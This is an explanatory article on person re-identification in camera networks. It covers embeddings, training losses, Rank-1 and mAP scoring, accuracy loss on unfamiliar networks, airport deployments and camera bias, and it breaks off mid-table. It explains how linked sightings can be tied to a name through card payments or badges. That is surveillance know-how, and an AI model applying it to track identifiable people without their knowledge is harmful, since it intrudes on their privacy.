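# Person re-identification across camera networks: why it transfers poorly, how it is improving, and what it means for privacy

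## What is person re-identification, and how does it work?

Person re-identification (re-ID) is the computer vision task of taking an image of a person from one camera and finding images of the same person from other cameras or other times. It does not require knowing who the person is. The software works mainly from the whole body and clothing, since surveillance cameras often film people from behind or from too far away to show a usable face.

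Person re-identification (re-ID) grew out of tracking people across several cameras. According to *Person Re-identification* (Zheng, Yang and Hauptmann, 2016), the term first appeared in a 2005 University of Amsterdam paper on recognising a person who leaves a camera's view and later returns. A year later, another group matched people by appearance alone, using images of 44 people from three cameras, and re-ID became a research subject of its own. Early systems compared hand-designed summaries of colour and texture. Researchers began using neural networks for re-ID in 2014, and these soon became the main method.

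### One search from start to finish

Suppose a child goes missing in a shopping centre. The staff have one clear picture of her from the entrance camera and want to know where else she has been. Their picture is the query, and the collection of images they search is the gallery. Because cameras record whole scenes, a person or a program must first crop the gallery images from the video.

A detector is a program that finds people in each frame and draws a box around each one; the contents of the box become a crop. Detectors make mistakes that carry over into the search. A box may cut off the legs, sit off-centre or contain only background. In *Person Re-Identification Meets Image Search*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2015) deliberately left such errors in Market-1501, their collection of about 32,000 crops of people outside a campus supermarket, because earlier collections used neat hand-drawn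 boxes that no working system would have.

Next, a neural network turns every crop into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. The numbers act as coordinates in a space with many dimensions, and the network is trained to place images of the same person close together. *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017) uses 128 numbers per image. Individual numbers need not represent nameable traits such as height or shirt colour. The system can compute and store the gallery's embeddings in advance, so a new query passes through the network only once, and the system then calculates the distances between its embedding and the stored ones. Some older designs had to run the query through the network again with every gallery image, which is impractical for a large gallery.

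The arithmetic is a comparison of the query with each gallery image. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, writes the similarity as

s(q, g) = 1 − d(f(q), f(g))

where q is the query image, g a gallery image, f the network and d a distance between embeddings. A common choice for d is cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings and ignores their lengths. The formula then becomes

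s(q, g) = f(q) · f(g) / (‖f(q)‖ ‖f(g)‖)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of the two embeddings' lengths. For example, if each embedding has just two numbers, a query at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 to a gallery image at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 to one at (1, 0).

Finally, the system sorts the gallery by similarity, highest first, and gives staff the ranked list without deciding whether any candidate is a match. Many systems then re-rank the list. One simple method uses the top results as new queries, which can find a picture of the child from behind that looks more like the second sighting than like the original photograph. A newer method gives the shortlist to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes both images and text. Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026), in *VLM-as-a-Judge for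 Person Re-Identification*, did this with the candidates from two re-ID models, on a hard test in which people change their clothes. The right person came first for 64% of queries, compared with 51% for the better of the two models alone, and no part of the system had been trained on images from that test.

### How the network learns

Training usually requires cropped images of many people, with several images of each person from more than one camera. Each image is labelled with a number that stands for the person. The people to be searched for later are not in the training images, so the network has to learn what distinguishes people in general instead of memorising individuals.

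A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. In their survey *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification*, Ye, Shen and colleagues (2020) found that one of the most popular training methods combines an identity loss with a triplet loss.

The identity loss treats training as a classification exercise. If the training images show 1,000 people, the network gets an extra layer that outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each person. The loss over n images is

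L_id = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ the person it really shows, and p the probability the network gives to that person. An image adds 0.11 to the sum if the network gives the right person a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1. So the loss rewards confidence in the right answer, and the network learns whatever separates each of the 1,000 people from the other 999. After training, engineers discard the extra layer and keep the embedding beneath it.

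The triplet loss acts on the embeddings directly. It takes three images: an anchor a, a positive p (the same person) and a negative n (somebody else).

L_tri = max(0, m + d(a, p) − d(a, n))

The margin m is a fixed number. The loss is zero when the stranger's image is at least m farther from the anchor than the same person's image is. With a margin of 0.3, distances of 0.3 to the positive and 0.5 to the negative give a loss of 0.1. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification* that distances of 1.3 and 1.5 give the same loss. The triplet loss depends only on the difference between the two distances, so it doesn't measure how tightly one person's images cluster.

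The results depend heavily on which triplets are used for training. Hermans and colleagues explain that the network soon stops learning from pairs of strangers in differently coloured clothes, but learns a lot from strangers who look alike or from one person in two very different poses. Yet choosing only the hardest cases in the whole collection would select largely outliers. They instead drew a small random batch and, for each image in it, used the batch's farthest image of the same person and nearest image of anyone else. Luo and colleagues start from a standard recipe in which each batch contains four images of each of 16 people, all scaled to 256 by 128 pixels.

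The two losses can conflict because the identity loss mostly shapes the angles between embeddings, while the triplet loss mostly shapes the straight-line distances, so one loss can rise as the other falls. Luo and colleagues put a normalising layer between them so that each loss acts on its own version of the embedding.

### Scoring a ranking

Researchers grade a re-ID system mainly by two numbers. Rank-1 is the share of queries whose top-ranked gallery image shows the right person. Mean average precision, or mAP, takes account of where all the correct images lie in the ranking. An invented example shows how they differ. Take two queries, each with a gallery of ten images, three of which show the right person:

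| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – |
| Query B | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Query A has a correct image on top and query B does not, so Rank-1 over the two queries is 50%.

Calculating mAP starts with the precision at each correct image in a ranking, which is the share of images up to and including that one that are correct. For query A, these values are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/8, so its average precision is 0.625. For query B, they are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.639. The mean of the two averages is 0.632, so mAP is 63.2%. Query B fails on Rank-1 but has slightly higher average precision because all three correct images appear in the first four, whereas an operator who wants every sighting would need to view eight images for query A.

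Zheng, Shen and colleagues introduced mean average precision (mAP) to re-ID because each query in Market-1501 has 14.8 correct images on average, and Rank-1 measures only whether the top-ranked image is correct. They also left images from the query's own camera out of the scoring, so that only matches between cameras count.

Both scores are usually calculated on the assumption that the person is somewhere in the gallery, but in a real search the person may not be. The system will still rank some image first, even if the missing child never passed another camera. Ye and colleagues call this more realistic case "open-set". The system then needs a similarity threshold below which it reports no match, and neither Rank-1 nor mAP measures how well that threshold works.

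### Face recognition, tracking and search by description

Face recognition is the technology closest to re-ID, and the two share techniques. The triplet loss, for example, was a key part of FaceNet, a face recognition network, before Hermans and colleagues made the case for using it in re-ID. The main difference is that re-ID can depend on clothing, which may identify someone only until the evening, whereas a face stays recognisable for years. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues tested two re-ID models on footage of 22 people, filmed by seven cameras in an office over seven months. One of the models, SapiensID, ranked the right person first for 65.5% of queries when people reappeared within a recording session, but for only 35.5% when the search spanned different days and people had changed clothes. SapiensID combines face and body recognition in a single model, so the two technologies are no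 longer fully separate.

Tracking a person within one camera is easier than re-ID in most respects. A tracker links a person's box in one frame to a box in the next, when the person has barely moved and looks much the same, while re-ID has to match people across all cameras and all times. A good similarity measure for one task can therefore be a poor one for the other. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed this with footage of vehicles in *Adaptive Affinity for Associations in Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking*. Re-ID distances misjudged 2.9% of pairs drawn from every camera and time, but 11.3% of pairs from a short stretch of one camera's video. In nearly all the extra errors, the system mistook different vehicles for the same one.

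Search by description starts from words, such as "red jacket, black rucksack", and returns everyone who fits. If forty people in the station fit that description, all forty are correct results. In re-ID, only one of them would be correct, because the aim is to find a particular person. That is still the aim when no picture exists and a written description is used as the re-ID query.

### How a chain of sightings gets a name

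Working systems combine these parts. *Multi Camera Connected Vision System with Multi View Analytics* (Munsif, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) surveys designs that combine tracking, re-ID and action recognition, which together can record where each person went and what they did there. *Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking by Hierarchical Clustering* (2017) describes one way to work out where each person went. The system first tracks people within each camera and averages the embeddings along each track. It then compares the tracks from all the cameras and joins the closest pairs first, until the smallest remaining distance reaches a threshold. It joins two tracks only if the gap between them is under a minute, and it never joins tracks that overlap in time unless they come from two cameras with overlapping views.

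Re-identification can link sightings of a person without knowing their name. It produces statements like "the person in track 812 is also the person in tracks 3,040 and 9,977". If another source then supplies a name for any one sighting, that name applies to all of them. Suppose the system links a person's sightings at a station entrance at 8:02, on a platform at 8:10 and at a kiosk at 8:31, where the person pays by card. The payment record contains the customer's name, which also identifies the person at the entrance and on the platform. A staff badge, a face match at one well-placed camera or a police officer's identity check could also provide the name, even weeks later if the operator has kept the linked sightings. Sometimes the operator has the names from the start. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues, for example, assume a gallery of enrolled people whose identities the operator knows, so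 a match immediately identifies the unknown person in the query. Jurisdictions differ on whether linked sightings without a name already count as biometric data.

Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each of five links is right nine times out of ten, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 59% of the time. Otherwise, a stranger's movements are recorded under the customer's name.

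### What "domain" means

In re-ID research, a domain is the set of conditions behind a collection of images: the cameras, places, light, season and people. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification*, describe each domain as having its own people and its own biases in background, lighting and viewpoint. A camera network counts as one domain because its images share many of these conditions. Its cameras have fixed heights and angles, and they record local people dressed for the same weather, against the same floors and walls, under the same lamps. Cameras within a network also differ, and some researchers treat each one as a separate domain. But a second network can differ in all these respects at once. Balasubramanian gives the example of a model trained on images from a university campus, which may fail to recognise people in a subway station.

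## How is transfer to a new camera network tested, and how much accuracy is lost?

Researchers measure transfer with cross-dataset tests, in which they train a model on one image dataset and then run searches in another that was not used in training. Each public dataset stands in for a camera network, so the results depend heavily on what a handful of datasets contain.

### The datasets

| Dataset | People | Images | Cameras | Setting |
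|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 1,501 | 32,668 | 6 | University campus, Beijing |
| CUHK03 | 1,467 | 14,097 | 10, in five pairs | University campus, Hong Kong |
| MSMT17 | 4,101 | 126,441 | 15 | University campus, indoors and outdoors |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 1,812 | 36,411 | 8 | University campus, North Carolina |
| VIPeR | 632 | 1,264 | 2 | Outdoors |
| PRID | 934, of whom 200 on both cameras | 1,134 | 2 | Street, Graz |
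| GRID | 1,025, of whom 250 on two cameras | 1,275 | 8 | Underground station |
| i-LIDS | 119 | 476 | 2 | Airport arrivals hall |
| RandPerson | 8,000 virtual characters | 1,801,816 | 19 | Computer-generated scenes |

Published counts vary, often because some authors include people who have no match. For example, *Person Re-ID in 2025* lists 1,404 people in DukeMTMC-reID. *DukeMTMC4ReID* (2017), which introduces a related dataset, lists another 408 as distractors, for a total of 1,812. CUHK03's cameras work in pairs, so some papers describe it as a two-camera dataset.

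All four of the large real datasets come from university campuses. Training on one and testing on another changes the cameras, buildings and weather, but not the kind of place. The small datasets cover a street, an underground station and an airport, and researchers normally use them only for testing. RandPerson is synthetic. To create it, Wang, Liao and Shao (2020, *Surpassing Real-World Source Training Data*) simulated a surveillance network in which several characters move at the same time. Later studies usually train on a subset of 132,145 images.

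Each large dataset has a fixed split between training and testing. Market-1501 has 751 people for training and 750 for testing. MSMT17 has 1,041 for training and 3,060 for testing, so most of its people appear only in the test. MSMT17's gallery contains 82,161 images, compared with 15,913 for Market-1501 and 5,332 for CUHK03.

### The rules of the tests

In a single-source test, researchers train a model on one dataset, such as Market-1501, and use it unchanged to search the gallery of another, such as MSMT17. The result shows how accurate a model trained on one camera network might be if a buyer deployed it directly on another.

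In a leave-one-out test, researchers train a model on several datasets, test it on one they held back, and then repeat the process with a different dataset held back. Scores are usually higher than after training on a single dataset because the model sees more people and more kinds of camera. Huaman, Sumari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Person Re-Identification Datasets and Approaches for Practical Real-World Implementations*, separated the effect of more varied data from the effect of more images. They trained MGN, a 2018 model that looks at parts of the body as well as the whole, and tested it on Market-1501. It reached 37% mAP after training on DukeMTMC-reID, 39% after training on CUHK03, and 52% after training on both. It still reached 52% when they cut the combined training set to the size of the larger dataset. In this case nearly all of the gain came from variety, although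 extra images also helped across their experiments.

Leave-one-out tests differ in the data they use. Lee and colleagues describe one version that trains only on the source datasets' training images and another that trains on all their images. Training on all the images raises the average mAP of BAU, a 2024 method, from 48.1% to 52.3%. Both versions train on CUHK-SYSU, a dataset of urban scenes that cannot be used for testing because it lacks matches between cameras. Other papers use DukeMTMC-reID instead, although it was withdrawn over ethical concerns.

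An older test trains on several large datasets and searches the four small ones, averaging the scores over ten random divisions into queries and gallery. Scores on this test are much higher. ReNorm, a 2024 method, averages 78.2% mAP on the four small sets but only 27.8% on MSMT17, even when trained on every image from three other datasets. One reason is that the small sets have fewer images to search. VIPeR has one image of each person from each camera, so a gallery drawn from one camera can hold at most 632 images. Each query also has only one correct answer, so its average precision is 1 divided by the rank of that answer.

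Adaptation tests, by contrast, let the model learn from unlabelled images of the network where it will work. In *Confidence-Guided Pseudo-Label Refinement for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Person Re-Identification* (2026), for example, the model first learns from labelled images in the source dataset, then trains further on images from the target dataset without their identity labels. Those images share cameras and surroundings with the test images, so the scores are not directly comparable with scores from tests where the model does not train on target images.

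The same paper also rules out using target labels to choose hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training. Papers on unseen networks are sometimes less strict. *DynaMix* (Mamedov, Konushin and Konushin, 2025) compared settings for its method by training on MSMT17 and testing on Market-1501. Changing one setting, which controls how soon images of a person can reappear in training, raised mAP from 62.9% to 71.7%. The model never trained on Market-1501, but its designers had seen which settings worked there, so its score on that dataset is probably a little higher than it would be on a truly new network.

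### How much accuracy is lost

DynaMix has some of the highest cross-dataset scores so far. The table compares it with PAT, a 2023 model that also combines features of body parts with features of the whole image. Each cell gives Rank-1, then mAP, in per cent.

| Training dataset | Model | Test on Market-1501 | Test on MSMT17 | Test on CUHK03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | PAT | 92.4 / 81.5 | 42.8 / 18.2 | 25.4 / 26.0 |
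| Market-1501 | DynaMix | 97.4 / 93.8 | 65.5 / 36.7 | 51.0 / 52.2 |
| MSMT17 | PAT | 72.2 / 47.3 | 75.9 / 52.0 | 24.2 / 25.1 |
| MSMT17 | DynaMix | 91.1 / 77.7 | 90.4 / 76.3 | 48.9 / 49.6 |
| RandPerson | PAT | 73.7 / 46.9 | 45.5 / 19.4 | 20.2 / 20.1 |
| RandPerson | DynaMix | 89.3 / 72.4 | 67.1 / 36.5 | 36.9 / 39.3 |

The most obvious comparison runs along a row. Trained on Market-1501, DynaMix scores 93.8% mAP at home and 36.7% on MSMT17, a fall of 57 points. But this mixes two things, since MSMT17 is a harder test for any model. Even when DynaMix trains on MSMT17 it reaches only 76.3% there. Reading down a column keeps the test the same and changes only the training, which gives a better estimate of what the move costs:

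93.8 − 36.7 = (93.8 − 76.3) + (76.3 − 36.7) = 17.5 + 39.6

So about 17 points of the drop are due to the harder test and about 40 to the unfamiliar network. In the other direction, the same calculation gives a loss of 16 points on Market-1501, from 93.8% to 77.7%. Measured by Rank-1, a DynaMix model not trained on MSMT17 puts the right person first for about two in three queries there, compared with nine in ten for one trained on it. On Market-1501, the Rank-1 difference is only six points.

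The loss may be so uneven because MSMT17 is larger and more varied than Market-1501. MSMT17 has 15 cameras, indoor and outdoor scenes, and several times of day and kinds of weather. Training on it therefore covers much of the variety in Market-1501, whose six cameras stood outside one supermarket. Training on Market-1501 covers little of what MSMT17 contains, and the model then has to search a gallery five times as large.

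CUHK03 provides a partial check on whether MSMT17 is better training data, because it is new to models trained on either Market-1501 or MSMT17. DynaMix and PAT both do slightly better on CUHK03 after training on Market-1501 than after training on MSMT17. Older models do benefit from MSMT17. Kang (2022), in *Is Synthetic Dataset Reliable for Benchmarking Generalizable Person Re-Identification?*, tested OSNet, a small network from 2019, and found 7.7% mAP on CUHK03 after training on Market-1501 and 13.8% after training on MSMT17. For recent models, the asymmetry seems to come more from how hard MSMT17 is as a test than from how useful it is for training.

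Accuracy after transfer has improved a lot. Kang trained ten models on Market-1501 and tested them on MSMT17. The weakest, PCB from 2018, scored 2.1% mAP, and the best, TransMatcher from 2021, scored 18.6%. PAT scored about the same as TransMatcher in 2023, and DynaMix has since doubled that. The share of accuracy that models keep after transfer has also grown. When tested on MSMT17, PAT trained on Market-1501 keeps 35% of the mAP it reaches when trained on MSMT17 itself, and DynaMix keeps 48%. When the test set is Market-1501, the shares are 58% and 83%.

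However, in every row of the table, DynaMix also trained on more than ten million images of people cropped from YouTube videos, with identity labels guessed by tracking software. PAT did not use these images. Mamedov and colleagues argue that adding them to methods not designed for them would make those methods worse. That may be so, but the table still compares two combinations of method and data rather than the methods alone. The extra images also mean that "trained on Market-1501" is only loosely true of DynaMix.

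With three labelled datasets instead of one, DynaMix improves further, to 71.0% Rank-1 and 43.2% mAP on MSMT17 and to 93.3% and 83.3% on Market-1501. It can compete with some models trained on images from the target network. Among the adaptation methods listed in *MDA framework* (2026), MTNet reaches 82.7% mAP when adapted from MSMT17 to Market-1501, five points more than DynaMix with MSMT17 as its only labelled dataset. From Market-1501 to MSMT17, MTNet reaches 32.1%, less than DynaMix achieves without any images from MSMT17.

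### Newer results, and some that do not fit

Work from 2026 mostly reports smaller improvements. *ALADIN* (2026) uses descriptions of clothing and other attributes to train an image model. Its mAP is 4.0 points higher than that of a plain ResNet-50, a standard image network, when trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC-reID, and 2.1 points higher in the other direction. *Object-Generalized Re-Identification*, a 2026 conference paper, lists earlier results on MSMT17, the highest of which is 31.1% mAP for CLIP-FGDI, a 2025 method trained on three datasets of people. The paper also reports results after retraining these methods on a mixture of five datasets showing different kinds of object, such as vehicles and animals. CLIP-FGDI fell to 15.8% on MSMT17, and BAU, another of the methods, fell from 24.3% to 2.7%, so variety in the training images can also reduce accuracy.

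A few published scores are hard to reconcile with the rest. *CityGuard* (2026) reports 47.8% mAP for AGW, the baseline model from Ye and colleagues' survey, after training on Market-1501 alone and testing on MSMT17. Kang reports 5.6% for AGW on the same transfer. Even the plain ResNet-50 in *CityGuard* scores 40.1%, more than DynaMix. A difference in training recipe seems unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. These scores are a poor basis for claims about progress until someone reproduces them.

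Smaller conflicts between papers are common. In the *DynaMix* results, BAU reaches 56.7% mAP on Market-1501 after training on three other datasets, but in the survey by Lee and colleagues it reaches 77.1%. The only difference in source datasets is that one test uses DukeMTMC-reID and the other uses CUHK-SYSU, yet this swap changes the score of another method, META, by less than two points. Gaps of a few points between papers may therefore mean little, and comparisons within one paper are safer.

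### A comparison of 11 models

Balasubramanian set out to make such a comparison in January 2026, with 11 models on nine datasets. The models differ in how they learned. OSNet and CLIP-ReID trained on labelled re-ID images, although CLIP-ReID started from CLIP, a general model that had learned from 400 million captioned images. SigLIP2 also learned from captioned images but had no re-ID training at all. The remaining models include DINOv2, which learned from images without captions or labels. These are the mAP scores of three of the models, in per cent:

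| Test dataset | OSNet | CLIP-ReID | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 | 3.37 | 66.22 | 5.64 |
| Market-1501 | 83.57 | 50.59 | 5.67 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 19.63 | 58.28 | 9.11 |
| CUHK03 | 5.86 | 39.83 | 2.81 |
| GRID | 21.85 | 38.61 | 4.56 |
| PKU-ReID (campus) | 1.90 | 43.68 | 3.52 |
| LaST (varied everyday scenes) | 2.73 | 16.32 | 13.69 |
| IUSReID (heavy occlusion, unusual views) | 0.86 | 13.93 | 1.46 |
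| CelebReID (photographs of celebrities) | 3.06 | 7.93 | 14.23 |

The original table's caption lists MSMT17 as the training set for the supervised models. This cannot be right for OSNet, which scores 83.57% on Market-1501 and 3.37% on MSMT17. Balasubramanian almost certainly used a copy trained on Market-1501. In Kang's tests, OSNet trained on Market-1501 scored 4.0% on MSMT17 and 7.7% on CUHK03, close to the figures here, while OSNet trained on MSMT17 scored 29.5% on Market-1501. Balasubramanian's paper also describes OSNet elsewhere as too specialised to Market-1501.

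The mistake affects the argument because the paper uses OSNet's collapse as its main evidence that supervised models fail on unfamiliar data. It then contrasts OSNet with CLIP-ReID, which did train on MSMT17. The two models differ in design, size, starting point and training set, so comparing them can't show which of these differences matters.

Balasubramanian also concludes that SigLIP2 beats supervised models on LaST, by 13.7% to 8.7%, and on CelebReID, by 14.2% to 5.8%. But neither supervised model in the table has those scores, and one of them, CLIP-ReID, leads on LaST with 16.32%. SigLIP2 does beat both on CelebReID, but Balasubramanian thinks the web images it was trained on probably included some of the same celebrities. If so, that result is weak evidence of how well SigLIP2 would recognize strangers on a new camera.

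CLIP-ReID is the best of the 11 models on seven of the nine datasets, including six it was not trained on. General models without re-ID training do badly on surveillance images. The paper describes SigLIP2 as stable across datasets, but its mAP is under 10% on most of them.

### Can computer-generated people serve as a test?

Because varied test sets are scarce, some researchers have considered synthetic ones. A simulation can include any number of people, cameras and lighting conditions, and its labels contain no errors. Its value as a test depends on whether the method that performs best on synthetic people also performs best on real ones.

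Kang studied this with ten models and ClonedPerson, a synthetic dataset whose characters wear clothes copied from photographs of real people. The study trained every model on each of five datasets in turn, ranked the models on each test dataset and compared the rankings. The measure was Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether two test datasets put the same one ahead. Without ties, it is

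τ = (n_c − n_d) / (N(N − 1)/2)

where N is the number of models, n_c the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and n_d the number on which they disagree. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Ten models make 45 pairs, so agreement on 42 of them gives (42 − 3)/45, or about 0.87.

Kang found that the average τ for Rank-1 was 0.870 between two real datasets and 0.866 between a real dataset and ClonedPerson. For mAP, the averages were 0.891 and 0.892. Kang found no significant difference using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and concluded that ClonedPerson is as reliable a benchmark as real data.

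The averages are good evidence that ClonedPerson can rank models, but the significance test adds little. It compared nine values with 12, and with so few values, only a gap above 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 would have been significant. The observed gaps were 0.17 and 0.25. The values are also not independent, since they come from the same ten models and the same few datasets. The models ranged from very weak to fairly strong, which makes them easier to rank than models of similar accuracy.

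Each τ compares models trained on the same dataset, so it does not show whether a synthetic test can choose between training datasets. In Kang's tables, TransMatcher scores 52.1% mAP on Market-1501 after training on real images from MSMT17 and 48.8% after training on synthetic images from RandPerson. On the synthetic ClonedPerson test, it scores 9.0% after training on MSMT17 and 22.1% after RandPerson. A developer who relied on ClonedPerson would therefore choose the worse training set for Market-1501. The low ClonedPerson scores also mean that a synthetic result can't be used to estimate accuracy on real cameras.

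Later work still uses real test sets. Mamedov and colleagues use RandPerson for training and test only on real images. *AIDA-ReID* (2026) also tests on synthetic people, from the older PersonX dataset, but mostly in an analysis separate from its main comparison.

### From benchmarks to working cameras

Standard tests leave out much of what a working re-ID system needs. Camps, Gou and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to run re-ID in a busy airport, and *From the Lab to the Real World* describes the system they designed and installed. Besides the matching algorithm, they had to build real-time detection and tracking, software that could handle many video streams without delay, and an interface for the staff. They report very good real-time performance and complain that most research papers ignore how anyone would use the algorithms.

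Slides from the same project, Camps and Sznaier's *Where does Video Analytics go next for TSA*, describe work at Cleveland's airport for the US Transportation Security Administration. A program that detects people walking the wrong way through an exit was already running day and night. In ten weeks it made 628 detections, with no misses and 12 false alarms. Following a chosen person across cameras was still in development, on two test networks of five and seven cameras with little or no overlap. The matcher, trained on pairs of images from VIPeR, placed the right person among its top 20 candidates 80% of the time. It is unclear from the slides whether that figure comes from airport footage.

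Karanam, Gou and colleagues (2016) also built a dataset from six of the airport's cameras, described in *A Systematic Evaluation and Benchmark for Person Re-Identification*. A prototype system found and tracked people in the video without human correction, producing 39,902 crops of 9,651 people. Only 1,382 of those people, or one in seven, appeared on two or more cameras. Nearly a quarter of the crops, 9,659, were false detections. The cameras were also angled down more steeply than those in most academic datasets, because they had been positioned for security.

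At the airport, then, a search for a randomly chosen person would usually have no correct match on another camera. Rank-1 and mAP leave out this open-set case. Market-1501 has an optional set of 500,000 distractor images, but the usual gallery of 15,913 images does not include them.

A larger gallery makes re-identification harder because it contains more lookalikes. Suppose that one in 10,000 images of other people resembles the query more than the correct image does. One or two wrong images would then rank above the right one in a gallery the size of Market-1501's, eight in one the size of MSMT17's, and 100 in a gallery of a million images. A single airport camera recording 30 frames a second for 12 hours produces 1.3 million frames, many of them with several people in view. *Improving Person Re-Identification with Temporal Constraints* (2021) points out that an airport may have thousands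 of cameras. Operators can narrow the search using travel times between cameras, but standard tests don't measure how well that works.

A working gallery also keeps growing during the search. Karanam, Lam and Radke studied this in *Rank Persistence* (2017), using ten hours of video from one camera at a light rail station. Seven actors each appeared in the morning and returned three times later in the day in slightly different clothes or accessories, among 535 candidates in all. Only one of the seven ever reached first place. In an example from a real surveillance system, the correct person entered the list in fifth place but stayed in the top ten for just ten minutes. The researchers proposed measuring the share of people who remain on a shortlist for a given time, since staff may look at the results only a few times an hour. Their matching method used hand-designed features and would be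 far less accurate than current models, but lookalikes still arrive throughout the day. *Measuring the Temporal Behavior of Real-World Person Re-Identification* (2018) describes a case in which the right person slipped from second to sixth place in about an hour and a half.

Long gaps in time are even harder to study with existing datasets. Karanam, Gou and colleagues divided their airport video into five-minute clips because they assumed travellers pass through quickly. Such a dataset can't be used to test whether a system recognises someone who returns the next day in another coat.

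Since realistic tests are expensive, it would help to know whether ordinary cross-dataset scores predict their results. Huaman and colleagues compared the two directly. They went back to the original video behind PRID, cut it into two-minute clips and ran an automatic detector. The system then searched each clip for a person who might not be there and, if it found a good enough match, showed 20 candidates to a security agent. Its finding rate (FR) is the share of clips containing the person in which it raised an alert and included the right person among the candidates. Its true validation rate (TVR) is the share of alerts that really included that person. The researchers combined the two as

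F1 = 2 · FR · TVR / (FR + TVR)

which is high only if the system misses few people and raises few false alarms.

For the four models tested, a model's score on the dataset it was trained on was almost useless for predicting its score in the live test. On Market-1501, all four reached between 86% and 89% mAP. In the live test, after training on three datasets together, their F1 scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.81. Cross-dataset tests predicted the live results much better. MGN usually scored highest in them, and it also scored highest in the live test. Cross-dataset tests were less reliable for choosing training data. MGN transferred better to CUHK03 from Market-1501 than from DukeMTMC-reID, but in the live test DukeMTMC-reID gave the better result, 0.76 against 0.69.

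The best score of 0.81 is encouraging for a model trained without footage from the city, but it somewhat overstates how well the model would perform in use. The researchers tried alert thresholds from 0 to 1 and reported the score for the one that worked best on the test itself. An operator would need labelled local footage to find that threshold. The test also covered only two cameras and 73 queries.

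## Why do models fail on cameras they were not trained on?

An embedding should describe only the person, but it also contains traces of the camera, the background and the angle of view. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) tested four models built to recognise people over long periods and found that simple linear formulas could recover the camera angle, along with the person's gender, from the embeddings. Such traces do harm when they alter the ranking, and they differ between camera networks.

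Researchers have demonstrated the effects of cameras, backgrounds and viewpoints by changing one at a time and keeping the rest of the system fixed. The evidence about local dress is less direct, because the main dataset for studying it also has unusual camera angles and difficult lighting. Changes in a person's clothing from day to day are a separate problem, which the usual cross-dataset tests leave out.

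### Camera bias

Camera bias is the tendency of embeddings to group images by camera as well as by person, which can spoil a search. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each walk past two cameras, and camera 2 has a colour cast that adds 2 to the second number of the embedding of every image it takes. The query is Ana's image from camera 1.

| Image | Embedding | Distance to query | Corrected embedding | Corrected distance |
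|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, camera 1 (query) | (2, 1) | – | (−0.5, 0) | – |
| Ben, camera 1 | (3, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| Ana, camera 2 | (2, 3) | 2 | (−0.5, 0) | 0 |
| Ben, camera 2 | (3, 3) | 2.2 | (0.5, 0) | 1 |

Without correction, the system ranks Ben's image from camera 1 ahead of Ana's image from camera 2. The correction subtracts each camera's average embedding, which is (2.5, 1) for camera 1 and (2.5, 3) for camera 2. This removes the offset between the cameras, so Ana's image ranks first.

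The usual scoring rules fully expose this error. Benchmarks exclude images of the right person taken by the query's camera, as *Person Re-identification with Bias-controlled Adversarial Training* (2019) points out, but they keep that camera's images of strangers in the gallery, so an offset can raise wrong images in the ranking but never correct ones. Staff searching for where else someone has been face the same problem.

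Song, Park and Lee (2025), in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification*, measured the bias in existing models. They computed embeddings for a whole dataset, used a clustering program to group similar ones, and checked how closely the groups matched the cameras. Their measure was normalised mutual information, which in its usual form is

NMI(U, V) = 2 I(U; V) / (H(U) + H(V))

Here U is the group an image falls into and V is its camera. H is the uncertainty about each on its own, and I is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The score ranges from 0, when an image's group gives no information about its camera, to 100, when groups and cameras match exactly.

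Even a perfect model would score above 0 on most datasets, because people do not pass every camera equally often. If someone passes only camera 3, their group contains only camera 3 images. The table gives the score for a perfect grouping by person, followed by the scores of three models trained on MSMT17. TransReID and SOLIDER learned from identity labels, and CC learned without them.

| Test dataset | Perfect grouping | SOLIDER | TransReID | CC |
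|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 (training cameras) | 19.2 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 32.5 |
| Market-1501 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| CUHK03 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 17.6 |
| PersonX (synthetic) | 0.0 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 20.6 |

The table only partly supports Song and colleagues' conclusion that the bias becomes more pronounced on unfamiliar data. TransReID exceeds the perfect score by 4.4 on its training cameras and by 7.2 on Market-1501, but SOLIDER's excess is smaller on Market-1501 than on MSMT17. Scores from datasets with different numbers of cameras and people are also hard to compare. All three models show some excess bias on every unfamiliar dataset, and CC shows a lot even on its training cameras.

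Better evidence comes from removing the bias and seeing what happens to accuracy. Song and colleagues normalised the embeddings camera by camera:

f̂ᵢ = (fᵢ − m_c) / σ_c

where fᵢ is the embedding of image i, c its camera, m_c the average embedding from that camera, and σ_c the standard deviation of each number in those embeddings. The method needs to know which camera took each image but not who is in it. It also leaves the network itself unchanged. These are the mAP scores before and after, in per cent, for models that trained on MSMT17:

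| Model | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | MSMT17 (training cameras) |
|---|---|---|---|
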